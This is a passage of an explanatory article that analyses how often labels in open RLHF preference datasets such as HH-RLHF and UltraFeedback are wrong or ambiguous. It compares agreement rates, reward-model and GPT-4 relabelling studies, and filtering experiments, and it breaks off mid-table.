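# The share of wrong or ambiguous labels in open RLHF preference datasets

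## What a preference label records and how often annotators agree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. Each judgement is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Two of the most widely used publicly available collections of these pairs are HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, and UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 judged the responses.

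Most estimates of the share of wrong labels in HH-RLHF are near 25%, but they don't all measure the same thing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, got about 25% by counting the pairs on which reward models trained on the data still scored the rejected response higher. The rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers also gives an estimate of 24.5%, but only if both groups err equally often and independently. Under other assumptions, the same agreement rate could mean that 37% of the labels are wrong or that none are.

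### From a pair to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses from one or more language models. A human or machine judge picks the better response. Some projects collect many pairs at once by ranking several responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had workers rank four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

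The pairs then train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt.
- $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
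- $P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$.

The reward gap is the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the judge picks $y_c$, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ over all pairs. It treats wrong labels the same as right ones, so a wrong label pushes up the score of the worse response.

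Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges sometimes pick the lower-scoring response. When the scores differ by 1, they do so 27% of the time, and these choices are consistent with the model. An ordinary dataset should therefore contain many labels that go against what most people would prefer.

The last step trains the policy, the language model that people will actually use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this reward:

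$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy generates $y$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from that model. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs.

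### HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected HH-RLHF by having crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at each turn, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In about 118,000 comparisons, the workers chose the more helpful and honest response. In another 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the worker's pick is the worse one.

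Anthropic did not define "helpful" or "harmful" strictly and let workers follow their own intuitions. It selected workers for the quality of their writing, without checking their labels, and did not expect them to verify facts. Workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The task was close to a forced choice, but workers could mark how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences, and each remaining comparison counts as a plain win for one response.

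UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of human workers to score each response, and two responses to the same prompt with different scores make a pair. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, in much the same way. GPT-4 rated each response separately from 1 to 5, with half points allowed, and the researchers paired responses whose scores differed.

A label derived from separate ratings of two responses can differ from a direct choice between them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate responses one at a time and also compare them in pairs. The ratings implied a different verdict from the direct comparison on 58% of 500 pairs, counting "equal" as a separate verdict. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo also did both tasks and was inconsistent on 59.4%.

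### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

A label is wrong if it marks as chosen the response that is worse by the stated criterion. Wang and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which someone asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." The rejected response suggests breaking the material into smaller parts, reviewing it every day, avoiding distractions and staying well rested. The label seems wrong under any reasonable meaning of "helpful."

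A label is ambiguous if careful judges disagree about which response is better or see no difference between the two. In another of their examples, someone wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. An annotator could have chosen either response without making a mistake.

Annotators also disagree on pairs whose responses differ greatly, because they want different things from a response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements in two datasets to causes such as differing views on how a response should be organised and how a model should refuse a request. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators repeatedly encountered pairs for which they could not confidently choose the better response.

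Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, separate noise from informative disagreement by whether a task has a true label. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one, so disagreement about the count is noise from inattention or unclear instructions. Identifying sexist language depends on the annotators' own experience and beliefs, so disagreement reflects differences among them. A preference pair can be like either task, and the stored label looks the same in both cases.

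### How often judges agree

The agreement rate is how often two judges pick the same response. Guessing between two gives 50%.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Much of the argument about HH-RLHF depends on this figure, but it comes from only about 320 test pairs, giving it a standard error of nearly 3 points. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

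Ouyang and colleagues report higher agreement among OpenAI's labellers. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test that the first had passed, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so screening probably did not produce the agreement.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's work on summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and fired the weakest. Labellers agreed with researchers 73 ± 3% of the time and with each other 72% of the time, excluding comparisons where either side was indifferent. The researchers agreed among themselves on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Some of that increase must come from people pointing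 out what others had missed, but some may come from people giving way to each other.

Bansal and colleagues measured agreement differently from Anthropic, so their 62.7% does not confirm Anthropic's 63%. They compared a fourth annotator with the majority of three others, allowed "equal" as an answer, and gave half credit when only one side had said "equal". Zhou and colleagues allowed no ties and gave their student annotators a list of features to look for in each response. Agreement was 70% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

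Newer studies have not changed the range much. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement approaching 80% on 300 samples, with ties allowed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is more informative because it had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". The prompts came from the participants' own chat histories, so nobody was better placed to judge the responses. The sample is tiny, but if people fail to repeat their own choice about a third of the time, one shouldn't expect two different people to agree on 90% of pairs.

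### What an agreement rate implies about errors

Suppose every pair has a better response, and two judges each miss it with probability $e$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

For 63% agreement, $e$ is 24.5%. For InstructGPT's 72.6% it is 16.4%. (The equation has a second solution, 75.5% in the case of HH-RLHF, on which both judges are usually wrong. Nobody believes it, but the agreement rate alone can't exclude it.)

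If researchers are always right, every disagreement is the crowdworker's mistake, and 37% of the labels are wrong. If researchers err on 10% of pairs, the crowdworkers' error rate is about 34%.

Or suppose that judges never make mistakes. Some share $c$ of the pairs are coin flips, on which each judge picks at random, and every judge sees which response is better on the rest. The judges agree on all the clear pairs and on half of the coin flips, so $A = 1 - c/2$. An agreement rate of 63% then means that 74% of the pairs are coin flips and no labels are wrong.

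| Who was compared | Agreement | Error rate if both judges err equally | Wrong labels if one judge is always right | Coin flips if nobody errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and crowdworkers, HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 24.5% | 37% | 74% |
| Annotators, helpfulness (Zhou and colleagues) | 70% | 18.4% | 30% | 60% |
| Training labellers, InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 54.8% |
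| Labellers and researchers, summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 16.1% | 27% | 54% |
| Annotators, harmlessness (Zhou and colleagues) | 86% | 7.6% | 14% | 28% |

Disagreement presumably comes from a mixture of wrong labels and ambiguous pairs, and a mixture fits the agreement rate as well as either cause alone. If 40% of the pairs in HH-RLHF are coin flips, an error rate of about 17% on the other 60% brings agreement to 63%, and wrong labels make up 10% of the whole. An agreement rate alone cannot separate error from ambiguity, because it gives one equation with at least two unknowns. Kraus and Kroll recommend measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, over percent agreement. That is good practice, but it doesn't solve this problem. When guessing gives 50% agreement, kappa is $2A-1$, where $A$ is the agreement rate, so the value of 0.26 for HH-RLHF adds no information.

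Collecting several labels on the same pair helps show whether disagreement is random. In OpenAI's summary data, Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single label. If the disagreements were all coin flips, the vote would have matched no better than a single label. Independent errors at the rate implied by the 72% would predict 78%, so the labellers were evidently picking up something in common. This doesn't prove that the outvoted labeller was wrong, since a pair on which 83% of people honestly prefer one summary and 17% the other would produce the same numbers. The check isn't possible in HH-RLHF, where each pair has only one label, chosen by the worker holding the conversation.

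The 24.5% figure also assumes that judges make errors independently. If two judges both trust a response because it contains links, they can agree and both be wrong, and the formula then understates the error rate. Annotators can also agree because they were all given the same bad criterion. Kraus and Kroll recount how a UCLA project sorted television shows by violence, using rules designed to produce agreement. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime show.

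### Labels with no preference behind them

All of these calculations assume that the judge had a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that often there was none. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Annotators may also interpret the criterion differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be consistent while they disagree on pair after pair.

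Their most striking case comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a standard greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed 57% of them as reflecting no real preference. Because they chose these cases for their inconsistency, the 57% doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings overall.

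In PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful a prompt is. Dropping the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators also rated harm 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out in a large group.

Annotators in PluriHarms score single prompts from 0 to 100 and don't compare responses, so 18.6% is not an error rate for preference labels. A flipped verdict shows only that the remaining annotators were stricter, not that the removed annotators were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choices between responses of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

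Even with that concession, some labels can be called wrong. Anthropic gave HH-RLHF workers loose instructions, but it did tell them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only responses that were also honest. A worker who rewards a made-up link has broken that rule, whatever they felt about the response. The label on the study-tips pair is wrong under any ordinary meaning of "helpful", whether the worker misread the screen, clicked the wrong button or had no view. For the many pairs where the judgment depends on what "helpful" means, Anthropic left the meaning to the worker, so anyone who calls those labels wrong has to supply their own criterion.

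## Relabelling HH-RLHF: four methods and their results

Each pair in HH-RLHF has only one label, so checking a label requires a second judge. Researchers have used people, GPT-4, reward models trained on HH-RLHF, and a committee of reward models from other developers. The automated judges each disagree with roughly a quarter of the labels. But a judge can disagree with a label because the label is wrong, because the judge is wrong, or because the pair is ambiguous and the judge and the original annotator happened to choose different responses.

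### Reward models trained on the same labels

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on 90% of HH-RLHF's roughly 170,000 pairs, each time in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps (chosen minus rejected) for each pair. The average was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained to score the chosen response higher. The pair in which "That's a tough one" was chosen over study tips had an average gap of −5.86, and the pair about a running routine had one of 0.0027.

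To test whether the gap tracks label quality, they ranked the held-out pairs by gap, split them into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 which response in each pair was better. GPT-4's agreement with the original labels rose with the gap, from 16.4% in the lowest group to 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. But the lowest group is only about 3% of the held-out set, so its 16.4% doesn't represent the whole flagged quarter. Near zero, GPT-4 opposed fewer than half the labels. If it opposed two thirds of the flagged labels on average, both GPT-4 and the reward models would disagree with about 17% of all labels.

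Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths predicted the held-out labels worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. They conclude that the lowest 20% of labels are incorrect and the next 20% ambiguous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sorting by gap fills the lowest tenths with labels that go against the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained only on such labels learns the reverse pattern and does badly on ordinary labels, whether or not the original pattern was right.

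The same circularity affects the 25% figure. If mistakes are scattered at random, the models can learn the pattern from the correct labels, and the mistakes stand out. If many workers make the same mistake, such as rewarding broken links, the models learn it too, and may then flag the label of the one worker who checked the link and rejected the response. Using ten models doesn't help much with this, because all ten learned from the same labels.

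The flagged share also depends on how long the models train, because it is the share of training labels that the averaged models get wrong. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on the training data keeps rising after the first pass, while accuracy on held-out data does not. More passes would therefore lower the 25% even if the labels stayed the same. Comparisons between datasets are more informative if the training is similar. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, reports about 15% for OpenAI's summary data, where labellers and researchers also agreed more often than in HH-RLHF.

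In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) got 26% in much the same way, but with one reward model, which the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. In the abstract, the 26% applies to parts of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the human labels, but in the results it is a share of all 160,800 pairs. For 18% of the pairs, the reward model scored the rejected response higher both before and after training on HH-RLHF. For another 8%, it did so only after that training.

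Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and derived a preference from the marks. The marks gave no preference on 73% of pairs. On the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 86% of the labels that matched the reward model's preference both before and after training, but with only 34% of those that contradicted it both times, so many of the latter may well be wrong. For labels that matched the reward model's preference before training but not after, agreement was 47%, about what chance would produce, so the reward model's disagreement with those labels is little help in judging whether they are wrong.

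### GPT-4 as the judge

An LLM judge that hasn't been trained on the labels avoids most of this circularity. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They called a label "same" if GPT-4 picked the chosen response at least three times, and "vague" if it split two to two. They gave "opposite" the same definition as "same", evidently by mistake, but they must have meant that GPT-4 picked the rejected response at least three times. They counted pairs with toxic chosen responses, identical responses or an empty response separately.

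These shares follow from their counts:

| Part of HH-RLHF | Pairs | GPT-4 opposed the label | GPT-4 split two to two | Removed as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 76,256 | 27.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Helpful, base (test) | 2,341 | 23.0% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Helpful, rejection (test) | 2,746 | 30.1% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Helpful, online (test) | 1,134 | 42.2% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Harmless, base (test) | 2,307 | 21.0% | 5.0% | 39.1% |

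The training set of 76,256 pairs is less than half of HH-RLHF. It probably came from rm-static, a smaller version of the data that Liu and colleagues link to. It seems to contain few harmlessness pairs, if any, because GPT-4's toxicity check removed 39.1% of the harmlessness test set but only 0.8% of the training set, about the same as in the helpfulness test sets. The 27.5% is therefore best read as a figure for helpfulness labels.

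The share of opposed labels is highest in the online set, which Anthropic collected using later models that it kept retraining during collection. When GPT-4 gave a verdict on those pairs, it matched the label only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. One plausible reason is that later models more often produce two good responses, leaving the worker little to choose between. The result therefore doesn't establish that 42% of those labels are wrong.

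GPT-4 rarely split two to two, even on the online set. A judge guessing at random four times would split evenly 37.5% of the time (6 cases out of 16), so a split rate of 3.1% means that GPT-4 was guessing on at most about 8% of the training pairs. But this measures GPT-4's consistency, and people may still disagree about pairs on which GPT-4 always gives the same answer. For example, someone who always prefers direct answers over follow-up questions will be consistent on pairs that divide everyone else. The result also depends on how the question is asked. When Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo about one response at a time, its answers showed no difference between the two responses on 73% of pairs.

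GPT-4 could also have been consistent because of the order in which it saw the responses. The prompt that Liu and colleagues printed always puts the chosen response first and the rejected one second. LLM judges can favour a response because of its position, and Wang and colleagues randomised the order in their evaluations to limit this. The 27.5% figure is too low if GPT-4 favoured the first response and too high if it favoured the second. Asking again with the order reversed would have shown whether position affected the answers. Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic's workers judged most pairs on helpfulness and honesty, so some of the labels GPT-4 opposed may be right by the workers' criterion.

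GPT-4's own mistakes also raise the number of labels it opposes. Suppose that every pair has a better response, that a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, and that the judge independently errs on a share $j$ of the pairs. The judge opposes a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so the flagged share is

$$f = e(1-j) + j(1-e), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{f-j}{1-2j}.$$

With $f$ at 27.5%, 22% of the labels are wrong if the judge errs on 10% of pairs, and 12.5% are wrong if it errs on 20%. Wang and colleagues report 91% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, but they measured it on the outputs of their own trained models, which may be easier to compare than the pairs in HH-RLHF.

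### A committee of other reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, took eight reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and counted how many scored the chosen response higher:

| Reward models supporting the label | All pairs | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.11% | 6.78% | 8.02% |
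| 1 to 3 | 18.66% | 14.23% | 30.94% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.16% | 36.59% | 38.74% |
| All 8 | 37.07% | 42.40% | 22.29% |

The first two rows add up to 25.8% of all labels (21.0% of the helpfulness labels and 39.0% of the harmlessness labels). This total depends heavily on the cutoff. Yeh and colleagues count a tie, four votes out of eight, as high agreement. More than 5% of labels got exactly four votes, so counting ties as suspect would raise the total above 30%. Counting only unanimous rejections would lower it to 7%, and counting every label that at least one model opposed would raise it to 63%.

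One of the unanimously rejected labels is for a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, and the rejected one suggests a dog bed and toys. This label looks like a plain mistake. Labels with one to three votes are harder to judge. In one of these, the user asks which breed of dog is the smallest. The assistant says it doesn't know in the chosen response and asks whether the user has a type of dog in mind in the rejected one, so neither response is useful.

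Yeh and colleagues argue that their committee is less likely to have absorbed HH-RLHF's errors than models trained on it, but by their own description, five of the eight committee models had HH-RLHF in their training data. Those five were probably more likely to support the labels they were judging because they had already learned from them. The committee's advantage over Wang and colleagues' ten models is that its members also learned from other datasets. It still cannot answer that both responses are bad, which matters most for the harmlessness pairs.

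### People reading samples

To find out why labels and reward models disagree, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators read 160 pairs and explain their answers. They drew 40 pairs from each of the four levels of support, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators could answer that the chosen response was better, the rejected response was better, both were good, or both were bad. As in Anthropic's original task, the annotators had no strict definition of "better".

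The annotators agreed with a label more often when more reward models did. They also called both responses bad in a large share of the harmlessness pairs, especially those on which the reward models disagreed. Agreement among the annotators, corrected for chance, was only fair to moderate, so their majority verdict isn't ground truth either.

Yeh and colleagues sorted the problems they found into six sources:

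| Source of unreliability | Labels that no reward model supported and most annotators opposed | Pairs that most annotators called "both bad" | Pairs on which the annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
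| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

People have different criteria when, for example, one wants a direct answer and another prefers a follow-up question. They have different thresholds when they see the same flaw but disagree about how much it matters.

Each column has its own denominator. The 64% is the share of mistakes among labels that all eight reward models and most of the annotators opposed. Yeh and colleagues later write that 64% of human mistakes occur among the unanimously rejected labels, which is a different claim and doesn't follow from the table. Unanimously rejected labels are 7.11% of the dataset, so even if the annotators had opposed every one of them, a 64% error rate would put mislabelling in this group at about 4.6% of all labels. There are presumably more mistakes among the labels that some reward models supported, but the study gives no rate for those.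 The 64% is also based on at most 40 pairs.

Some of the sorting is debatable. In one example classed as mislabelled, a user asks how to organise a funeral for a friend's relative. The chosen response recommends contacting a funeral provider, but the annotators preferred the rejected one because it suggests asking the friend first. Their preference is reasonable, but the original label is not clearly wrong. In an example classed as subjective, a user who has already heard about the San Diego Zoo asks for more places to visit, and the chosen response recommends the zoo again. That label is arguably wrong.

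Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, checked factual accuracy rather than preferences. They used GPT-4o to pick out mathematics questions from HH-RLHF, sampled 50 and had three annotators check the answers labelled "chosen". More than 40% of these answers were incorrect.

Góral and colleagues describe their result as an annotation error rate of around 40%, but it is the rate at which the chosen answer to a maths question is false. The label isn't necessarily wrong in these cases, because the rejected answer may be just as bad or worse. In one of their examples, a user asks for $z$ if $23z + 3 = 10$. The correct value is about 0.30. The chosen response gives 0.7 and the rejected one gives 2.6, so both are wrong, but the chosen one is closer. In another example, the chosen response gives the square root of 9 as 3.16 and the rejected one gives 3, so the label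 is wrong. The rate is based on only 50 examples, which gives it a standard error of about 7 points, and the models of 2022 were bad at maths.

### Why several figures are near 25%

| Method | What it measures | Result | Likely direction of bias as a rate of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF (Wang and colleagues) | Training pairs with an average reward gap below zero | About 25% | Too low if many workers share a mistake; too high if many pairs are ambiguous |
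| One reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other data (Revel and colleagues) | Pairs where the rejected response scores higher | 26% | The same |
| GPT-4, four samples (Liu and colleagues) | Pairs where GPT-4 picks the rejected response at least three times | 27.5% | Too high from GPT-4's errors and ambiguous pairs; the effect of response order is unknown |
| Eight reward models (Yeh and colleagues) | Labels with at most three votes | 25.8% | Too low from training on the same labels and letting ties pass; too high from ambiguous pairs |
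| Three annotators (Yeh and colleagues) | Mislabelling among labels that all reward models and most annotators opposed | 64%, or at most about 4.6% of the dataset | The 64% is far too high for the whole dataset; the 4.6% leaves out mistakes in other groups |
| Three annotators (Góral and colleagues) | False chosen answers to maths questions | Over 40% | Too high, because the rejected answer may also be false |

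Four of these results fall between 25% and 27.5%, but they don't independently confirm one error rate. Wang and colleagues and Revel and colleagues measured nearly the same thing, which is how often reward models fail to reproduce labels they trained on. Most members of Yeh and colleagues' committee had also trained on those labels. Six of the eight had trained on UltraFeedback as well, whose labels come from GPT-4, so the committee probably shares some preferences with Liu and colleagues' judge.

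The totals are also more alike than the separate results for helpfulness and harmlessness. On helpfulness pairs, the committee disagreed with 21.0% of labels, while GPT-4 disagreed with 27.5% in a training set that seems to consist mostly of such pairs. On harmlessness pairs, the committee disagreed with 39.0% of labels. GPT-4 disagreed with 21.0% in the harmlessness test set, after the toxicity check had already removed another 39.1%.

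Ambiguity alone could produce a disagreement rate near 25%. A judge who has to pick a response will disagree with about half of the labels that were coin flips. If half the pairs in HH-RLHF were coin flips and every other label was right, a perfect judge would still disagree with about 25% of the labels. The rate would also be about 25% if 30% of the pairs were coin flips and another 10% had wrong labels.

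## UltraFeedback and other datasets: why the estimates range so widely

Estimates for UltraFeedback vary much more than those for HH-RLHF. One method flags 6% of single responses, reward models' rankings differ from the labels on about 25% of pairs, and people disagree with GPT-4 on 31% to 40% of comparisons. Most of this spread comes from differences in method, since the 6% is a share of responses rather than pairs, and the people could also call a pair a tie.

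### How GPT-4's scores become labels

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected responses to 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also read each response on its own, wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

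A widely used version of UltraFeedback turns the overall scores into pairs. The response with the highest score becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected one, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes. A pair scored 9 and 8 therefore gets the same label as a pair scored 9 and 2. In a third of the pairs, the rejected response is the one with the second-highest score. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, point out that some pairs have the same score on both sides, which makes the label arbitrary.

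Choosing the response with the top score also concentrates mistakes. If GPT-4 wrongly gives a poor response a 10, that response will usually become the chosen one. Because each prompt has four responses, such mistakes in 1% of the scores could spoil nearly 4% of the pairs.

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found such mistakes in 2023 while preparing training data for its model Notus-7B. When it sorted the chosen responses by score, it noticed bad ones that GPT-4 had scored very high but criticised harshly. In most cases the score was 10, according to the model card for *notus-7b-v1*. Argilla first identified hundreds of cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, or about 3% of prompts if each example belongs to a different prompt. These are about as close to plain errors as anything in UltraFeedback, because GPT-4's critique contradicts its score.

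Argilla then rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four aspect ratings, and the chosen response changed for about 50% of prompts. The faulty scores can explain only a small part of that. The 50% isn't an error rate, because replacing one good response with another that is nearly as good counts as a change, and picking at random from four would change the choice 75% of the time. Rebuilding the pairs also made little difference to the trained model. Notus-7B, trained on the new pairs, differs from the earlier Zephyr-7B-beta only in its preference data, and it scored 7.30 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr.

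Some evidence favors the aspect ratings over the overall scores. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of score, along with other open datasets. On human comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, the model trained on aspect ratings picked the preferred response 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. On three other datasets, the two models were within a point of each other. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 applies a steadier standard when it sees all four responses at once.

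According to the notes in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, "cleaned" in the name of Argilla's later release refers to the removal of prompts that also appear in the TruthfulQA benchmark. The cleaning was not a second round of label correction.

### Reward models as second judges

Djuhera and colleagues used the reward model FsfairX to score both responses in every pair of five datasets. They then used DPO to train a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B twice on each dataset, once on all pairs and once without the pairs in which FsfairX scored the rejected response higher. The model averaged 50.09 on 14 benchmarks before DPO.

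| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Labels FsfairX confirmed | Benchmark average, all pairs | Benchmark average, disputed pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores | About 75% | 51.39 | 52.85 |
| TuluDPO | A mixture that includes UltraFeedback | 70–80% | 53.96 | 54.94 |
| ORPO | A mixture of high-scoring pairs from open datasets | 70–80% | 52.09 | 52.96 |
| HelpSteer2 | Averages of human ratings | 70–80% | 50.44 | 51.36 |
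| Code-Preference-Pairs | Bugs planted in the rejected code | More than in the others | 50.16 | 50.62 |

Dropping the disputed pairs helped on all five datasets. On UltraFeedback, it roughly doubled the gain from training, from 1.3 points to 2.8. The disputed pairs did more harm than good, at least on these benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. But their labels aren't necessarily wrong, because labels on nearly equal responses also add noise. HelpSteer2 seems to contain many such pairs, since its reward gaps cluster near zero.

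The same filter worked on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels. Dropping the disputed pairs raised the averages on two groups of benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.5 points for both models tested. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps, roughly the top 40%, lowered the averages by 0.2 to 1.5 points, which suggests that removing every close call can also remove useful data.

Code-Preference-Pairs is a partial check on FsfairX itself. Its rejected responses are working code with bugs inserted, so the labels should nearly always be right. When FsfairX scores the rejected version higher, probably either FsfairX is wrong or the two versions differ only in their comments. Bugs are probably easier to spot than differences in helpfulness, so FsfairX's error rate may well be higher on the other datasets.

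Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and SHP, which is based on community votes. This overlap probably raised its agreement with the labels, as with most of the committee that judged HH-RLHF, so the 25% disagreement rate is probably too low.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) suggests that this effect is small. It reports how often newer reward models agreed with the labels on 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, which was not trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with 73.0% of the labels, and a second general-purpose model, ArmoRM-8B, agreed with 74.6%. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, so neither result is clearly different from 75%.

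The component of ArmoRM that rates only safety agreed with 45.2% of the labels. *Helpful or Safe?* treats this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety. That may be so, but Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related conversations, and an automatic check by Djuhera and colleagues rated at least 95% of the samples in their datasets as safe. Most pairs therefore give a safety score little basis for preferring one response, so agreement near 50% is unsurprising, though 45.2% is about two standard errors below that.

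### How often people agree with GPT-4

Cui and colleagues had three students compare the responses in 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4's judgments matched those of individual students 59.7% of the time and the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Random guessing among the three options (first response, second response or tie) would match 33% of the time.

Counting every disagreement as a GPT-4 error would give an error rate of 40.3% or 31.4%. But the students agreed with each other only 54.7% to 58.1% of the time, so GPT-4 matched them slightly better than they matched one another. The students also called more ties than GPT-4 did. When a student calls a tie and GPT-4 picks a winner, that counts as a disagreement, although the pair may be ambiguous.

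Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback. The rest came from three test sets on which GPT-4 compared two responses without first scoring them separately. The figures are therefore better evidence about GPT-4 as a judge than about UltraFeedback's labels.

Some of the disagreement comes from GPT-4's mistakes. On reasoning tasks such as maths and coding, Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the correct answers. The resulting wins, ties and losses were close to the students' verdicts, whereas GPT-4 called fewer ties and more losses. But the sample may be tiny, because the published percentages (42.1%, 26.3% and 31.6%) would fit just 19 questions.

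### What Cleanlab flags

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied a single tool, the open-source library Cleanlab, to five datasets:

| Dataset | Who judged | Items | Flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
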